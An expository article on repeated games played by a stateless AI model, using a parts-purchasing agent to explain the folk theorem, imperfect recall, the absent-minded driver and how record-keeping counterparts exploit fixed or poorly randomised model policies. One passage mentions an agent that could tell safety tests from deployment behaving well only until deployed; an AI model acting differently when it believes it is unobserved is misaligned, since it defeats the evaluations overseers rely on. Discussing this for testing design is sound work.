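# Repeated games played by an AI model that cannot see the history

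## Repeated games and models that start afresh

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base their move on what happened in earlier rounds. Economists use such games to explain why parties who could cheat one another often refrain, because whoever cheats now will be punished later. This explanation assumes that the victim remembers being cheated, but an AI model often has no record of earlier rounds.

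A manufacturer might buy parts through a language model. Each Monday the firm's software starts a new instance of the model (a new run of the same weights with the same instructions) and gives it the supplier's current offer. The instance agrees terms, authorises a payment and ends. The supplier's sales manager has records of every order since the arrangement began. If the March delivery was poor, the manager knows about it, but the instance that receives the April offer has no record of it.

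A model's weights and instructions together determine its policy, the rule that every instance follows. A model is stateless when its instances receive no information about earlier rounds. The record-keeper is the other player, who remembers those rounds and can act on them. A repeated game has one-sided monitoring when one player observes past actions and the other observes nothing.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

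A single Monday's deal is the stage game, which the two sides repeat each round. Suppose they move at the same time. The supplier ships either parts that meet the specification or cheaper ones that pass a quick look, and the buyer either pays in full or withholds part of the payment on a pretext. Honest delivery and full payment count as cooperation, and the alternatives count as defection. With the payoffs below (the buyer's first, the supplier's second), the deal is a prisoner's dilemma.

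| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the static best response, the action with the highest payoff in the current round, ignoring later rounds. Two players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

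In a repeated game, payoffs from future rounds also count. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. A player who earns 3 in every round has a stream worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Impatience lowers δ, and so does doubt about whether there will be a next round. A supplier who sees an even chance of another order has a δ of about one half, even if the wait itself hardly matters.

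If both sides remember everything and follow the trigger strategy, each cooperates until it sees the other defect, then defects for good. A supplier who keeps cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ). One who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least one half. When δ is exactly one half, both choices are worth 6. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. When δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth about 5.7, so the supplier defects.

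A threat works only if the players would carry it out. Here they would, because once both expect defection, a player who went back to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. More generally, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the stage game, by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium for ever. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) attributes this result to the economist James Friedman.

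A harsher punishment could not bring the threshold below one half. A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In this game it is 1, because a player who always defects gets 1 or 5 each round, while one who cooperates risks getting 0. So no punishment can hold a cheat below 1 per round, and the trigger strategy already holds it to 1. A player can guarantee itself this payoff without remembering anything.

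Mutual cooperation in every round requires δ to be at least one half, but with these payoffs a less patient pair can still take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects and then the reverse. The player who cooperates first gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, which beats permanent mutual defection once δ reaches one quarter. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the dilemma in which taking turns doesn't help. Below one half, the only equilibrium is defection in every round, and at one half, cooperation under the trigger strategy also becomes an equilibrium.

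All of this requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they both know, they will defect in that round, since nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then can't affect what happens in the last, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that people nevertheless seem to cooperate in long games of fixed length. One explanation they discuss is that each player allows for a small chance that the other is "irrational" in some way, which gives an ordinary player a reason to act as if they were.

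### The folk theorem and what it takes for granted

The folk theorem generalises the trigger argument to other games and other bargains. In words: if the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce, and that gives each player more than its security value, is the result of some equilibrium of the repeated game. The simplest proof has everyone play their part in the bargain until somebody deviates, after which the others hold the deviator down to the security value for ever. (In two-player games where players may randomise, the most a player can guarantee itself equals the least the opponent can hold it to, so one number serves for both.)

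The weakness in that proof is that in some games punishing the other player also hurts the punisher, so a player who has already suffered the loss from a deviation may prefer not to punish. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin fix this with a punishment of limited length. After any deviation, both players switch for a set number of rounds to the actions that hurt their opponent most, then return to the bargain. Skipping the punishment is itself a deviation and restarts it. With this fix, the theorem holds for every two-player game in which the players see each other's past actions.

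The folk theorem shows which bargains are possible, whether fair or unfair. Suppose the buyer always cooperates while the supplier alternates between cooperating and defecting. The supplier averages 4 per round and the buyer 1.5. Because 1.5 is above the floor of 1, a sufficiently patient buyer with a perfect memory can accept this arrangement in equilibrium. Memory makes it possible for both sides to get 3 per round, but it doesn't guarantee either of them more than 1.

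The theorem does assume that deviations can be detected. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, presents a bound from joint work with Takuo Sugaya that quantifies this dependence. In any equilibrium, the gain a player forgoes by not deviating is at most the square root of the product of δ/(1 − δ), the detectability of the deviation, and the variance of the player's payoffs during equilibrium play. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals that players later receive. For a given detectability, more patience supports more cooperation. But if detectability is zero, the bound is zero at every δ below 1, so the player has no reason to forgo the best payoff of the current round.

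A buyer who cannot tell in April what arrived in March is playing a repeated game with the supplier without seeing its history. Whether a particular AI model is in the same position depends on what access people have given it to earlier rounds.

### What "stateless" means in deployed systems

Answering a request does not change a language model's weights, so any information an instance has about earlier interactions must be in the text it receives. Four common arrangements differ in what that text contains.

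The simplest case is a single call to an API, the interface through which a firm's software sends text to a model and gets a reply. As of late 2026, OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also describes its main interface as stateless. Google's *Interactions API* stores every request by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, but the stored text reaches the model only if the developer's software passes along the identifier of the earlier interaction. Without that identifier, the next call starts without the earlier text, so a purchasing agent that runs on such calls is stateless towards every supplier, even one it has dealt with many times.

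In the second arrangement, the caller's software continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one, or by naming a stored conversation whose messages the provider then attaches. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to its conversation objects, which developers can reuse across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after the last request. Either way, the model processes the earlier text again each time, which is why OpenAI charges again for all the earlier input in a chain.

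Within such a conversation, the model can see the earlier messages. If a supplier breaks a promise made three messages ago, the model can still see the promise. If the supplier comes back next week and the software opens a new conversation, it no longer can. The model also relies on whoever sends the history to send it accurately. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier replies they submit need not have come from its model, Claude. This is harmless when the buyer's own software keeps the transcript, but it matters a good deal when the counterpart sends the calls to the model, because the counterpart can then delete an awkward round or insert a friendlier one.

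The third case, consumer products with memory across sessions, has changed the most. ChatGPT's early memory consisted of notes that the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though it does not retain every detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar feature that is on by default for individual plans and carries over to Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, the Gemini app also has a memory setting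 that is on by default.

These products, then, ordinarily keep some memory of a returning user. The memory is tied to the user's account, and the user controls it. A Claude user can pause the memory, wipe it, switch it off for one chat or open an incognito chat that draws on none of it. A ChatGPT user can delete what the system has remembered or start a temporary chat in "unpersonalized" mode. OpenAI reserves only a limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations, which it keeps separate from personalisation. If the user is the other player in the game, the user can therefore decide whether the model has access to earlier rounds, and can hide past behaviour from the model while still remembering it.

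The purchasing agent is better off in this respect, because a memory in the manufacturer's account could hold notes on the supplier that the supplier cannot delete. This helps only if someone at the manufacturer has switched the memory on and the notes include what the supplier did.

The operator may also keep records that the model never sees. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and by default holds them for up to 30 days, separately from the stored data that lets an application continue a task. Developers on the paid tier of Google's interface can read their stored interactions in a web console. The manufacturer will also have invoices and delivery notes. The model is still stateless, but the purchasing manager can look through the files, find that the supplier has been shipping poor goods since March, and drop the supplier or rewrite the agent's instructions.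 The firm has then punished the supplier, after a delay that depends on how often someone checks the files. If the manager's software copied even one line of the delivery record into each new prompt, the model itself could respond to the supplier's past conduct.

### Training as slow memory

Logs can also reach a model through training. When a developer trains the next version on conversations with the current one, past rounds affect the new version's weights and therefore its policy.

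AI companies commonly train on chats from consumer accounts. Anthropic asked its existing users to choose by October 8, 2025 whether it may train on their new or resumed chats, and it keeps the data for five years if they agree. OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT conversations when the relevant setting is on. Google trains its generative models on saved Gemini activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and saving is on by default for adults. Gemini users can instead open a temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours and does not train on.

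Training is a clumsy way to respond to a particular counterpart. The response arrives with the next version of the model, long after the round that prompted it, and it changes the model's policy towards everyone. Google also disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so those reviewers' feedback concerns how people behave in general. A model might learn this way that suppliers who offer large discounts tend to ship poor parts, but it is unlikely to learn that a particular supplier did so in March.

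Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. If the manufacturer builds its agent on bare API calls and keeps the default terms, the agent deals with the supplier each Monday with no memory of earlier weeks, and the next version of the model will know no more about last year's deliveries than this one does.

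## What a player without history can do

In a repeated game, a strategy gives the player's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history that could arise. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. A round of the parts deal can end in four ways, so there is one possible history before the first round (the empty one), four before the second and sixteen before the third. Over three rounds, a strategy for a buyer who remembers everything must therefore cover 21 situations. With two actions available in each, there are 2²¹, or about two million, strategies that don't randomise.

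A player who cannot tell some histories apart has fewer plans to choose from. In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený describe many kinds of limited memory with a function φ, which they call a factor. It maps the set H of all histories to a set X of what the player can perceive. If φ has the same value for two histories, the player cannot distinguish them. A strategy σ is factor-based when σ = ω ∘ φ, where ω maps each perception to an action or to probabilities over actions.

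If φ keeps only the last k rounds, the player has bounded recall. If X is a set of k internal states and each round moves the player from one state to another, the player is a k-state automaton. In both cases, the new perception depends only on the old one and the latest round. Levínský and colleagues use this property to prove that the opponent has a best reply that depends on the history only through φ.

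For a stateless model, φ maps every history to the same point, so the model is a one-state automaton. Its ω contains a single action or a single set of probabilities, which all instances use every week, so it can play only a stationary strategy. Of the two million plans, the stateless buyer can follow only two, always paying in full and always withholding. It can also randomize, but only with the same probability of paying in full every week.

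A player without history cannot use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, because it needs two states, one for a supplier who delivered honestly last time and one for a supplier who didn't. The trigger strategy also needs two states, and the player never leaves the second after entering it. The limited punishments of Fudenberg and Maskin need more than two, because the buyer has to count the rounds until the punishment ends.

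A player that cannot see the history also cannot forgive. Paying in full after a bad delivery is not forgiveness if the buyer would have paid in full anyway. Nor can the buyer show gratitude by paying a little extra because the supplier rushed an order last month. Withholding payment at random one week in ten is not punishment, even when it happens to follow a bad shipment, because the buyer is equally likely to withhold payment after a good one.

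### Dates, wording and reminders

An instance still sees its own round. In Levínský and colleagues' treatment of stochastic games, where circumstances (the "state") can change from round to round, the action depends on the current state as well as on φ. A stateless buyer can therefore accept a cheap offer and refuse an expensive one. Its strategy is stationary, meaning that it gives the same offer the same response, or the same odds of each response, in any week.

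But the text of the current round can contain information about earlier ones. It does if the instance would have received different text had somebody acted differently in the past.

Including the date in the prompt lets the policy vary over time. It gives no information about anyone's conduct, because the date is the same whatever the supplier shipped in March. In the notation of Levínský and colleagues, the action under this clock-dependent strategy is ω(t, φ), which depends only on t when φ has only one value. The buyer can play its half of a turn-taking arrangement by paying in full in odd weeks and withholding in even ones. It can also pay in full until the end of December and then stop. But it can't make any of this conditional on what the supplier does. If the supplier cheats in a week when it was supposed to cooperate, the buyer still cooperates the week after.

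An instance can learn slightly more from a round number than from a date. If the purchasing manager drops any supplier caught cheating, an instance in round 20 can infer that the manager caught nobody in the first 19. But this is true of every history that reaches round 20, so it doesn't help the instance treat one such history differently from another.

A prompt whose wording depends on past events gives the model some memory. Suppose the software inserts the number of usable parts in stock into the prompt. If many of the March parts failed, the April number is lower. A policy that pays in full only when stock is above some level will then tend to punish the supplier for the March failures, even though nobody intended to give the model a memory. The signal is noisy, since stock also falls when the factory is busy. A manager who changes "be friendly" to "be firm" after a run of complaints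 also passes information about the past to the model. In both cases φ takes more than one value and the model is no longer stateless, even if the provider describes the interface as stateless.

The counterpart may also mention the past. For example, a supplier might say that all its recent deliveries passed inspection. The model can respond to this claim, but learns nothing from it if the supplier would say the same after failed inspections. An honest supplier's claim would be informative, but withholding payment from suppliers who admit to bad deliveries gives them a reason to stop admitting them. An inspector's signed certificate is informative if the supplier cannot forge it, because whether the supplier can produce one depends on what it shipped.

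### Many instances as one forgetful player

So far, "the buyer" has meant all the Monday instances together, which is a modelling choice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that when people run the same source code many times, it can be useful to treat the copies as one agent whose parts have different information. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, trace this idea to a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its agents share the same interests, act on different occasions and follow instructions, and those instructions together form the organisation's strategy. A manufacturer that writes one prompt for all the Monday instances fits this description closely.

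Game theorists draw such a player's situation as a tree of decision points and group the points the player can't tell apart into information sets. A player has perfect recall if, at each point, it can reconstruct the information sets it has passed through and the actions it took there. The buyer has imperfect recall because its April instance doesn't know that its March instance withheld part of the payment. Imperfect recall differs from not knowing what is in an unopened crate, which can happen to a player with a perfect memory.

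The stateless buyer has an extreme form of imperfect recall that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness: two decision points on the same path through the game tree lie in the same information set, so the player cannot tell whether it has been there before. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, measure the degree of absentmindedness by the largest number of points on one path that share an information set. If the buyer acts on fifty Mondays with no date in the prompt, all fifty decision points share one information set, so the degree is fifty. Adding the date splits that set into fifty. This removes the absentmindedness, but recall is still imperfect because the April instance has no record of what the March instance did.

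People sometimes want an AI agent to be unable to see its history. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of safety tests run in simulation. An agent that can tell a test from the real world might behave well only until it is deployed, so testers need it to be unable to tell the two apart and to forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

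### Fresh coins and shared coins

A stateless buyer can pay in full with probability one half in two ways. Each instance can toss its own coin, or the manager can toss one coin in January and write the result into every instance's instructions.

| Payments in weeks 1 and 2 | A fresh coin each week | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Full, partial | 1/4 | 0 |
| Partial, full | 1/4 | 0 |
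| Partial, partial | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Game theorists call the fresh coins a behaviour strategy and the shared coin a mixed strategy. A player using a mixed strategy picks one complete plan at random before play starts, then follows it without randomising again. By Kuhn's theorem, the two kinds of strategy are equivalent in games of perfect recall. Any strategy of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives every course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

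A buyer with perfect recall can reproduce the shared coin by tossing in week 1, then looking back in week 2 and repeating what it did. It can reproduce the fresh coins by drawing a whole schedule of payments in advance. A stateless buyer can do neither, because the instance in week 2 can't look back and no stationary plan contains a full payment followed by a partial one. The equivalence in Kuhn's theorem therefore fails in both directions. If the prompt includes the date, the manager can reproduce the fresh coins by drawing a dated schedule and writing it into the instructions, but fresh coins still can't reproduce the shared one.

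Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, point out that the theorem relies on players who can remember a history of any length. Their example is a player who tosses a coin every round for ever. Any equivalent mixed strategy must choose among infinitely many sequences of actions, and producing most of those takes unlimited memory. They show that when strategies have finite memory, randomising only at the start cannot reproduce everything that randomising during play can.

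Instances of a language model ordinarily randomize independently, since each samples its own text. To share a random result, they need something outside the model, such as software that puts the same random number into every prompt. Tewolde and colleagues exclude shared randomness from their analysis because such coordination would imply a form of memory. This memory is very limited, because the number contains no information about the supplier and the instances cannot use it to punish anyone. A supplier who knows how the instances use the number can also work out all the later payments from the first.

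A shared coin can still help a player without history. In the "forgetful penalty shoot-out" of Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She shoots only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper then tries to guess the side. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will go there. If she tosses a fresh coin for each choice, the choices differ half the time, and she would do better (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) by always picking the same side. The game has no equilibrium with fresh coins, but it has one with a shared coin that sends her left twice or right twice with equal probability.

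In other problems the coins need to be independent. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones and cannot contact its operators for a day. If every phone shows the same content, the operators learn very little, so each phone should randomise for itself.

### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver is planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. A driver who takes neither reaches a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

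Suppose the driver continues past each exit with probability p. The chance of ending up at the motel is p² and the chance of getting home is p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting gives 0, never exiting gives 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The driver needs a new toss at each exit, because following a single toss made in the bar would mean either leaving at the first exit or never leaving, and neither gets the driver home. A driver who could count the exits would do better still by continuing at the first and leaving at the second, which guarantees a payoff of 4.

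The driver does all of this planning in the bar, but may reconsider on reaching an exit. Suppose first that the driver can't randomise, so the best plan is never to exit. A driver following that plan is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now seems to have an expected payoff of 2 (half of 0 plus half of 4), against 1 for staying on the road. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, even though everything has happened as expected.

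Randomising does not remove the problem. Let α be the probability that this is the first exit. A driver who can reset p for the rest of the trip expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(p + 4(1 − p)),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), as long as that is not negative. Under the original plan the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, which makes α equal to 3/5. The formula then gives p = 1/3 in place of 2/3. According to the driver's own sum, the switch raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who made it would make it at the first exit, on every trip, and would average 1 instead of 4/3. The only plan that survives this kind of reconsideration is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

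### Choosing a policy and choosing within an instance

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only the action there. The same reasoning will apply separately at the other exit, so the driver should treat the behaviour there as given. If the driver follows the original plan at the other exit, exiting now has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The 2 is the expected payoff after passing the first exit, with a one-third chance of home and a two-thirds chance of the motel. The driver is therefore indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan.

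The driver's beliefs change on the road, even if the plan shouldn't. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the highway at each of two exits with probability one half. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4, so the passenger should refuse to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 there. At an exit, without knowing which one it is, the passenger puts the chance at 1/3 and should buy. Buying at the exits is consistent with refusing at the start, because the rule "buy at every exit" gains $5 on average when judged from the start. A passenger who follows it buys two tickets on trips that reach the end, but often only one on trips that don't.

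Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to Piccione and Rubinstein's setup because he holds that an information set should never contain two decision points on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe his alternative as having two agents, either of whom may face the first exit and each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each exits with probability 1/3, which matches the plan the driver would make at the bar. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, follow Barton Lipman in judging that Gilboa agrees in substance with Aumann's group.

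Piccione and Rubinstein object to Gilboa's game, pointing out that it has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gives a payoff of 2, which the original driver cannot achieve. Instances with the same weights and prompt cannot achieve it either, because they would have to follow different policies. Piccione and Rubinstein also do not see why a driver must regard a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances are about to recur.

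Treating the other occasions as fixed can let a bad policy pass the test. Tewolde and colleagues consider a longer highway on which the driver collects 6 by continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. A driver whose policy is always to exit gains nothing by continuing once, since leaving at the next exit also earns nothing. The policy therefore passes the test at every exit but earns 0, while continuing with probability 2/3 would average 8/9. When the driver can't randomise, the test can also reject every policy. Wei Dai (2009), in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, notes that neither pure policy passes in the original problem, although never exiting is better than always exiting. He asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute the plan made at the bar and carry it out.

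Committing to the best advance plan seems right for a stateless model, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call it "obviously the normative rule". The developer and the manufacturer choose the policy together, so they are in the position of the driver in the bar. An instance is in the position of the driver at an exit, and its reasoning is part of the policy's output. If one Monday's instance accepts an argument for departing from the plan, the others will tend to accept it too, since they receive the same text, and the supplier then faces a new policy rather than a single exception.

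An instance can allow for this by asking what would happen if every instance made the same choice. It then judges a change by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game. Tewolde and colleagues show that when each player has only one information set, this method leads to the same equilibria as choosing whole policies in advance. A stateless model that sees no date meets that condition. For the driver, the method again gives p = 2/3.

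The driver's second thoughts assume a power to reset the policy from now on. The instance lacks that power, since it normally cannot edit the instructions that later instances will receive. If the manufacturer's software allowed such edits, an instance that had seen a bad delivery could leave a warning for the next instance, and the model would no longer be stateless.

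## What records are worth against a fixed policy

The supplier's record of past deals is valuable while the supplier is still learning the buyer's policy. Once it fully understands the policy, it can do just as well without the record.

### The best reply to a known policy

The theorem of Levínský and colleagues applies when a player's factor φ is recursive, meaning that each new perception depends only on the previous one and the latest round. For any discount factor below 1, the opponent then has a best reply that uses only φ and never randomises. Even a strategy that uses the whole history does no better.

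The proof turns the game into a problem with a single decision maker. Because the first player's strategy is fixed, the opponent can treat that player as part of the environment, like weather with known odds. The result is a Markov decision process: in each round the decision maker observes a state, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Here the states are the values of φ. If the first player takes action b with probability ω(x)(b) when φ has the value x, the opponent's expected reward for action a is

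r(x, a) = Σ ω(x)(b) · u(b, a),

where u is the opponent's payoff and the sum runs over the first player's actions. Recursiveness ensures that x and the two actions determine the next state.

Levínský and colleagues show that the opponent cannot gain from details of the history that φ leaves out. They take any strategy that uses such details and average its choices over all the histories that look the same in the decision process. The averaged strategy has the same expected payoff in every round. They then apply a 1965 theorem by Derman, which guarantees that some best strategy always takes the same action in a given state. What can happen from a state doesn't depend on how play got there, so an action that is best there stays best on every visit.

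For a stateless model, φ has a single value, so the decision process has a single state, and repeating one action forever is a best reply. Suppose the buyer pays in full with probability 0.9 each week. A supplier averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by always being honest and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 by always shipping cheap parts, so the best reply is to ship cheap parts every week. Records of when the buyer withheld payment don't help the supplier, because the chance of it happening next week is one in ten whatever happened before. If the prompt includes the date and the odds vary with it, the best reply is a schedule of actions by date, which the supplier could also write out in advance.

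The theorem can fail when φ is not recursive. Levínský and colleagues give an example that can be restated in terms of a buyer who pays a bonus in week 2 if the supplier used road transport in week 1, and another in week 4 if it used rail in week 3. Let φ have one value when a bonus is due and a second value otherwise. A supplier who sees only φ can't tell week 1 from week 3, so it must choose road with the same probability in both and can expect only one bonus, while a supplier with a calendar collects both. This problem cannot arise with a stateless model, because a factor with only one value is always recursive.

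### Press and Dyson on short memory

Press and Dyson (2012) write in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that when the same game is repeated indefinitely, "the player with the shortest memory in effect sets the rules of the game". This seems to favour the player who remembers less.

Call the forgetful player X and the other Y. Both remember the recent history H₀, but only Y remembers the older history H₁. X's move depends on H₀ alone, so for a given H₀ it is independent of anything Y does with H₁. The players' scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs. Y could therefore switch to a strategy that ignores H₁ and chooses each move y with probability

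P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) · P(H₁ | H₀),

where the sum runs over the older histories. This is Y's original behaviour averaged over everything X has forgotten, and it leaves both scores unchanged. If X is stateless, H₀ is empty and the formula gives the overall frequency of each of Y's moves.

For example, a supplier who plays tit-for-tat against the buyer above ships good parts nine weeks in ten, because the buyer pays in full nine weeks in ten. Each side averages 2.89, the same as if the supplier ignored the buyer's payments and shipped good parts at random nine weeks in ten. The buyer's lapses and the supplier's retaliation coincide only by chance, because the buyer's next payment doesn't depend on the last delivery.

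Press and Dyson thus prove that Y's extra memory adds nothing to the set of possible scores, but not that those scores are good for X. The buyer's fixed policy limits the average payoffs to a line. At one end, the supplier is always honest, and the buyer gets 3.2 to the supplier's 2.7. At the other end, the supplier always cheats, and the buyer gets 0.1 to the supplier's 4.6. The supplier chooses the point on this line, so the buyer can expect 0.1, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always withholding payment.

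The strategies that made Press and Dyson's article famous serve X well, but X must remember the previous round to use them. In one example, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating a cooperator and 0 after mutual defection. An opponent who adapts to this strategy does best by always cooperating, and then X averages about 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. A stateless model cannot play this way, because it must use the same probability in all four cases.

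LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, extend the argument from long-run averages to discounted payoffs. They show that if one player's strategy uses a recursive factor with bounded memory, the other can replace any strategy, however complex, with one that uses the same factor and gives both players the same payoffs. The replacement works for every payoff table at once. Against a stateless buyer it is easy to calculate. If the supplier's original strategy ships good parts with probability xₜ in week t, the replacement ships them every week with probability

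(1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

Most ways of grouping histories are not recursive. LaPorte and colleagues count about ten billion ways to group the possible outcomes of two rounds, and only 78,721 of them are recursive. Every grouping based on the last round alone is recursive.

If the opponent remembers past moves, the best reply may require memory too, though sometimes of different moves. In an example from LaPorte and colleagues, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The opponent always cooperates if the player cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates 85% of the time if the player cooperated in one of them, and otherwise defects. A player who always cooperates averages 2 points per round, but one who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 2.05. To alternate, the player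 has to remember its own last move but none of the opponent's.

This fits a general result for additive games, where each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other's. *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) proves that if the opponent in such a game responds to a player's last n actions, the player has a best reply that depends only on its own last n − 1 actions. The result does not cover the parts deal, which is not additive because 3 + 1 does not equal 5 + 0.

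A memoryless player can outscore an opponent with memory when both are still searching for a good strategy. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of players who tried new strategies at random and tended to keep those that scored higher. When cooperating cost a fifth of the benefit it gave the other player, memoryless players averaged 0.18 and opponents who remembered the last round averaged 0.24. Full cooperation would have given both 0.8. When cooperating cost half the benefit, the memoryless players averaged slightly more than their opponents, 0.052 against 0.049. Schmid and colleagues explain that players with fewer strategies to try discover defection sooner. A deployed model does not search for strategies between rounds, so it wouldn't gain this advantage.

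### Learning the policy from records

The best-reply theorem assumes that the record-keeper knows the policy, but the record-keeper may have to learn it by watching. Similarly, Press and Dyson note that Y has to play or simulate the game for long enough to find the averages before it can calculate its short-memory replacement.

Matching pennies illustrates what this learning is worth. Each player shows heads or tails, and the record-keeper wins 1 from the model if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the model shows heads 60% of the time. A record-keeper who knows this policy always shows heads and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. One who doesn't know it yet can count the model's heads while choosing each move by a fair coin toss, which averages 0 whatever the model does.

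Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent observations falls far from its expected value. The record-keeper misjudges the bias if heads make up no more than half of n observations, and the chance of this is at most

e^(−2n × 0.1²) = e^(−0.02n).

The bound is about 13.5% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 250. The true risk after 100 rounds is lower, just under 3%. A smaller bias takes longer to detect and earns less per round. If the model showed heads 51% of the time, the record-keeper would need 10,000 rounds to lower the bound to 13.5%, and would then gain only 0.02 a round.

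A human player who kept losing would probably change something. The stateless model cannot notice that it is losing, and it shows heads 60% of the time in round 1,000 just as it did in round 1. The record-keeper's old observations therefore remain valid until someone changes the model or its instructions. (In some games a player gains when its opponent learns its policy, as a shop with fixed prices may do when customers learn not to haggle.)

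The model can make the records worthless by showing heads at random exactly half the time. Against this equilibrium mixture, the record-keeper averages 0 whatever it plays. But a model that always plays 50–50 can't exploit an opponent's mistakes. The defence doesn't work in the parts deal, where the supplier earns more by cheating than by being honest, however often the buyer pays in full.

### How well language models randomise

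Language models often have biases far larger than 60%. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models, in separate calls, to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. All of them nearly always gave the answer with the higher stated probability. When the stated probability of "1" was 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2 calls out of 100. Raising the temperature to its maximum, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made essentially no difference. In a version of matching pennies, models worked out the right mixture but did not play it.

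In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) measured what an opponent could gain from such habits. Six models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, played matching pennies in fresh conversations. In some versions, the player trying to match would win much more by matching on one action than on the other. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each action half the time, because its mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent between actions and the opponent's prizes hadn't changed. With the largest prize, the models chose the high-prize action in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned before answering. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

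When the two prizes were equal, the models' choices looked evenly split only because Foster had varied the order of the options. Google's Gemma 4 picked the first option in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every one.

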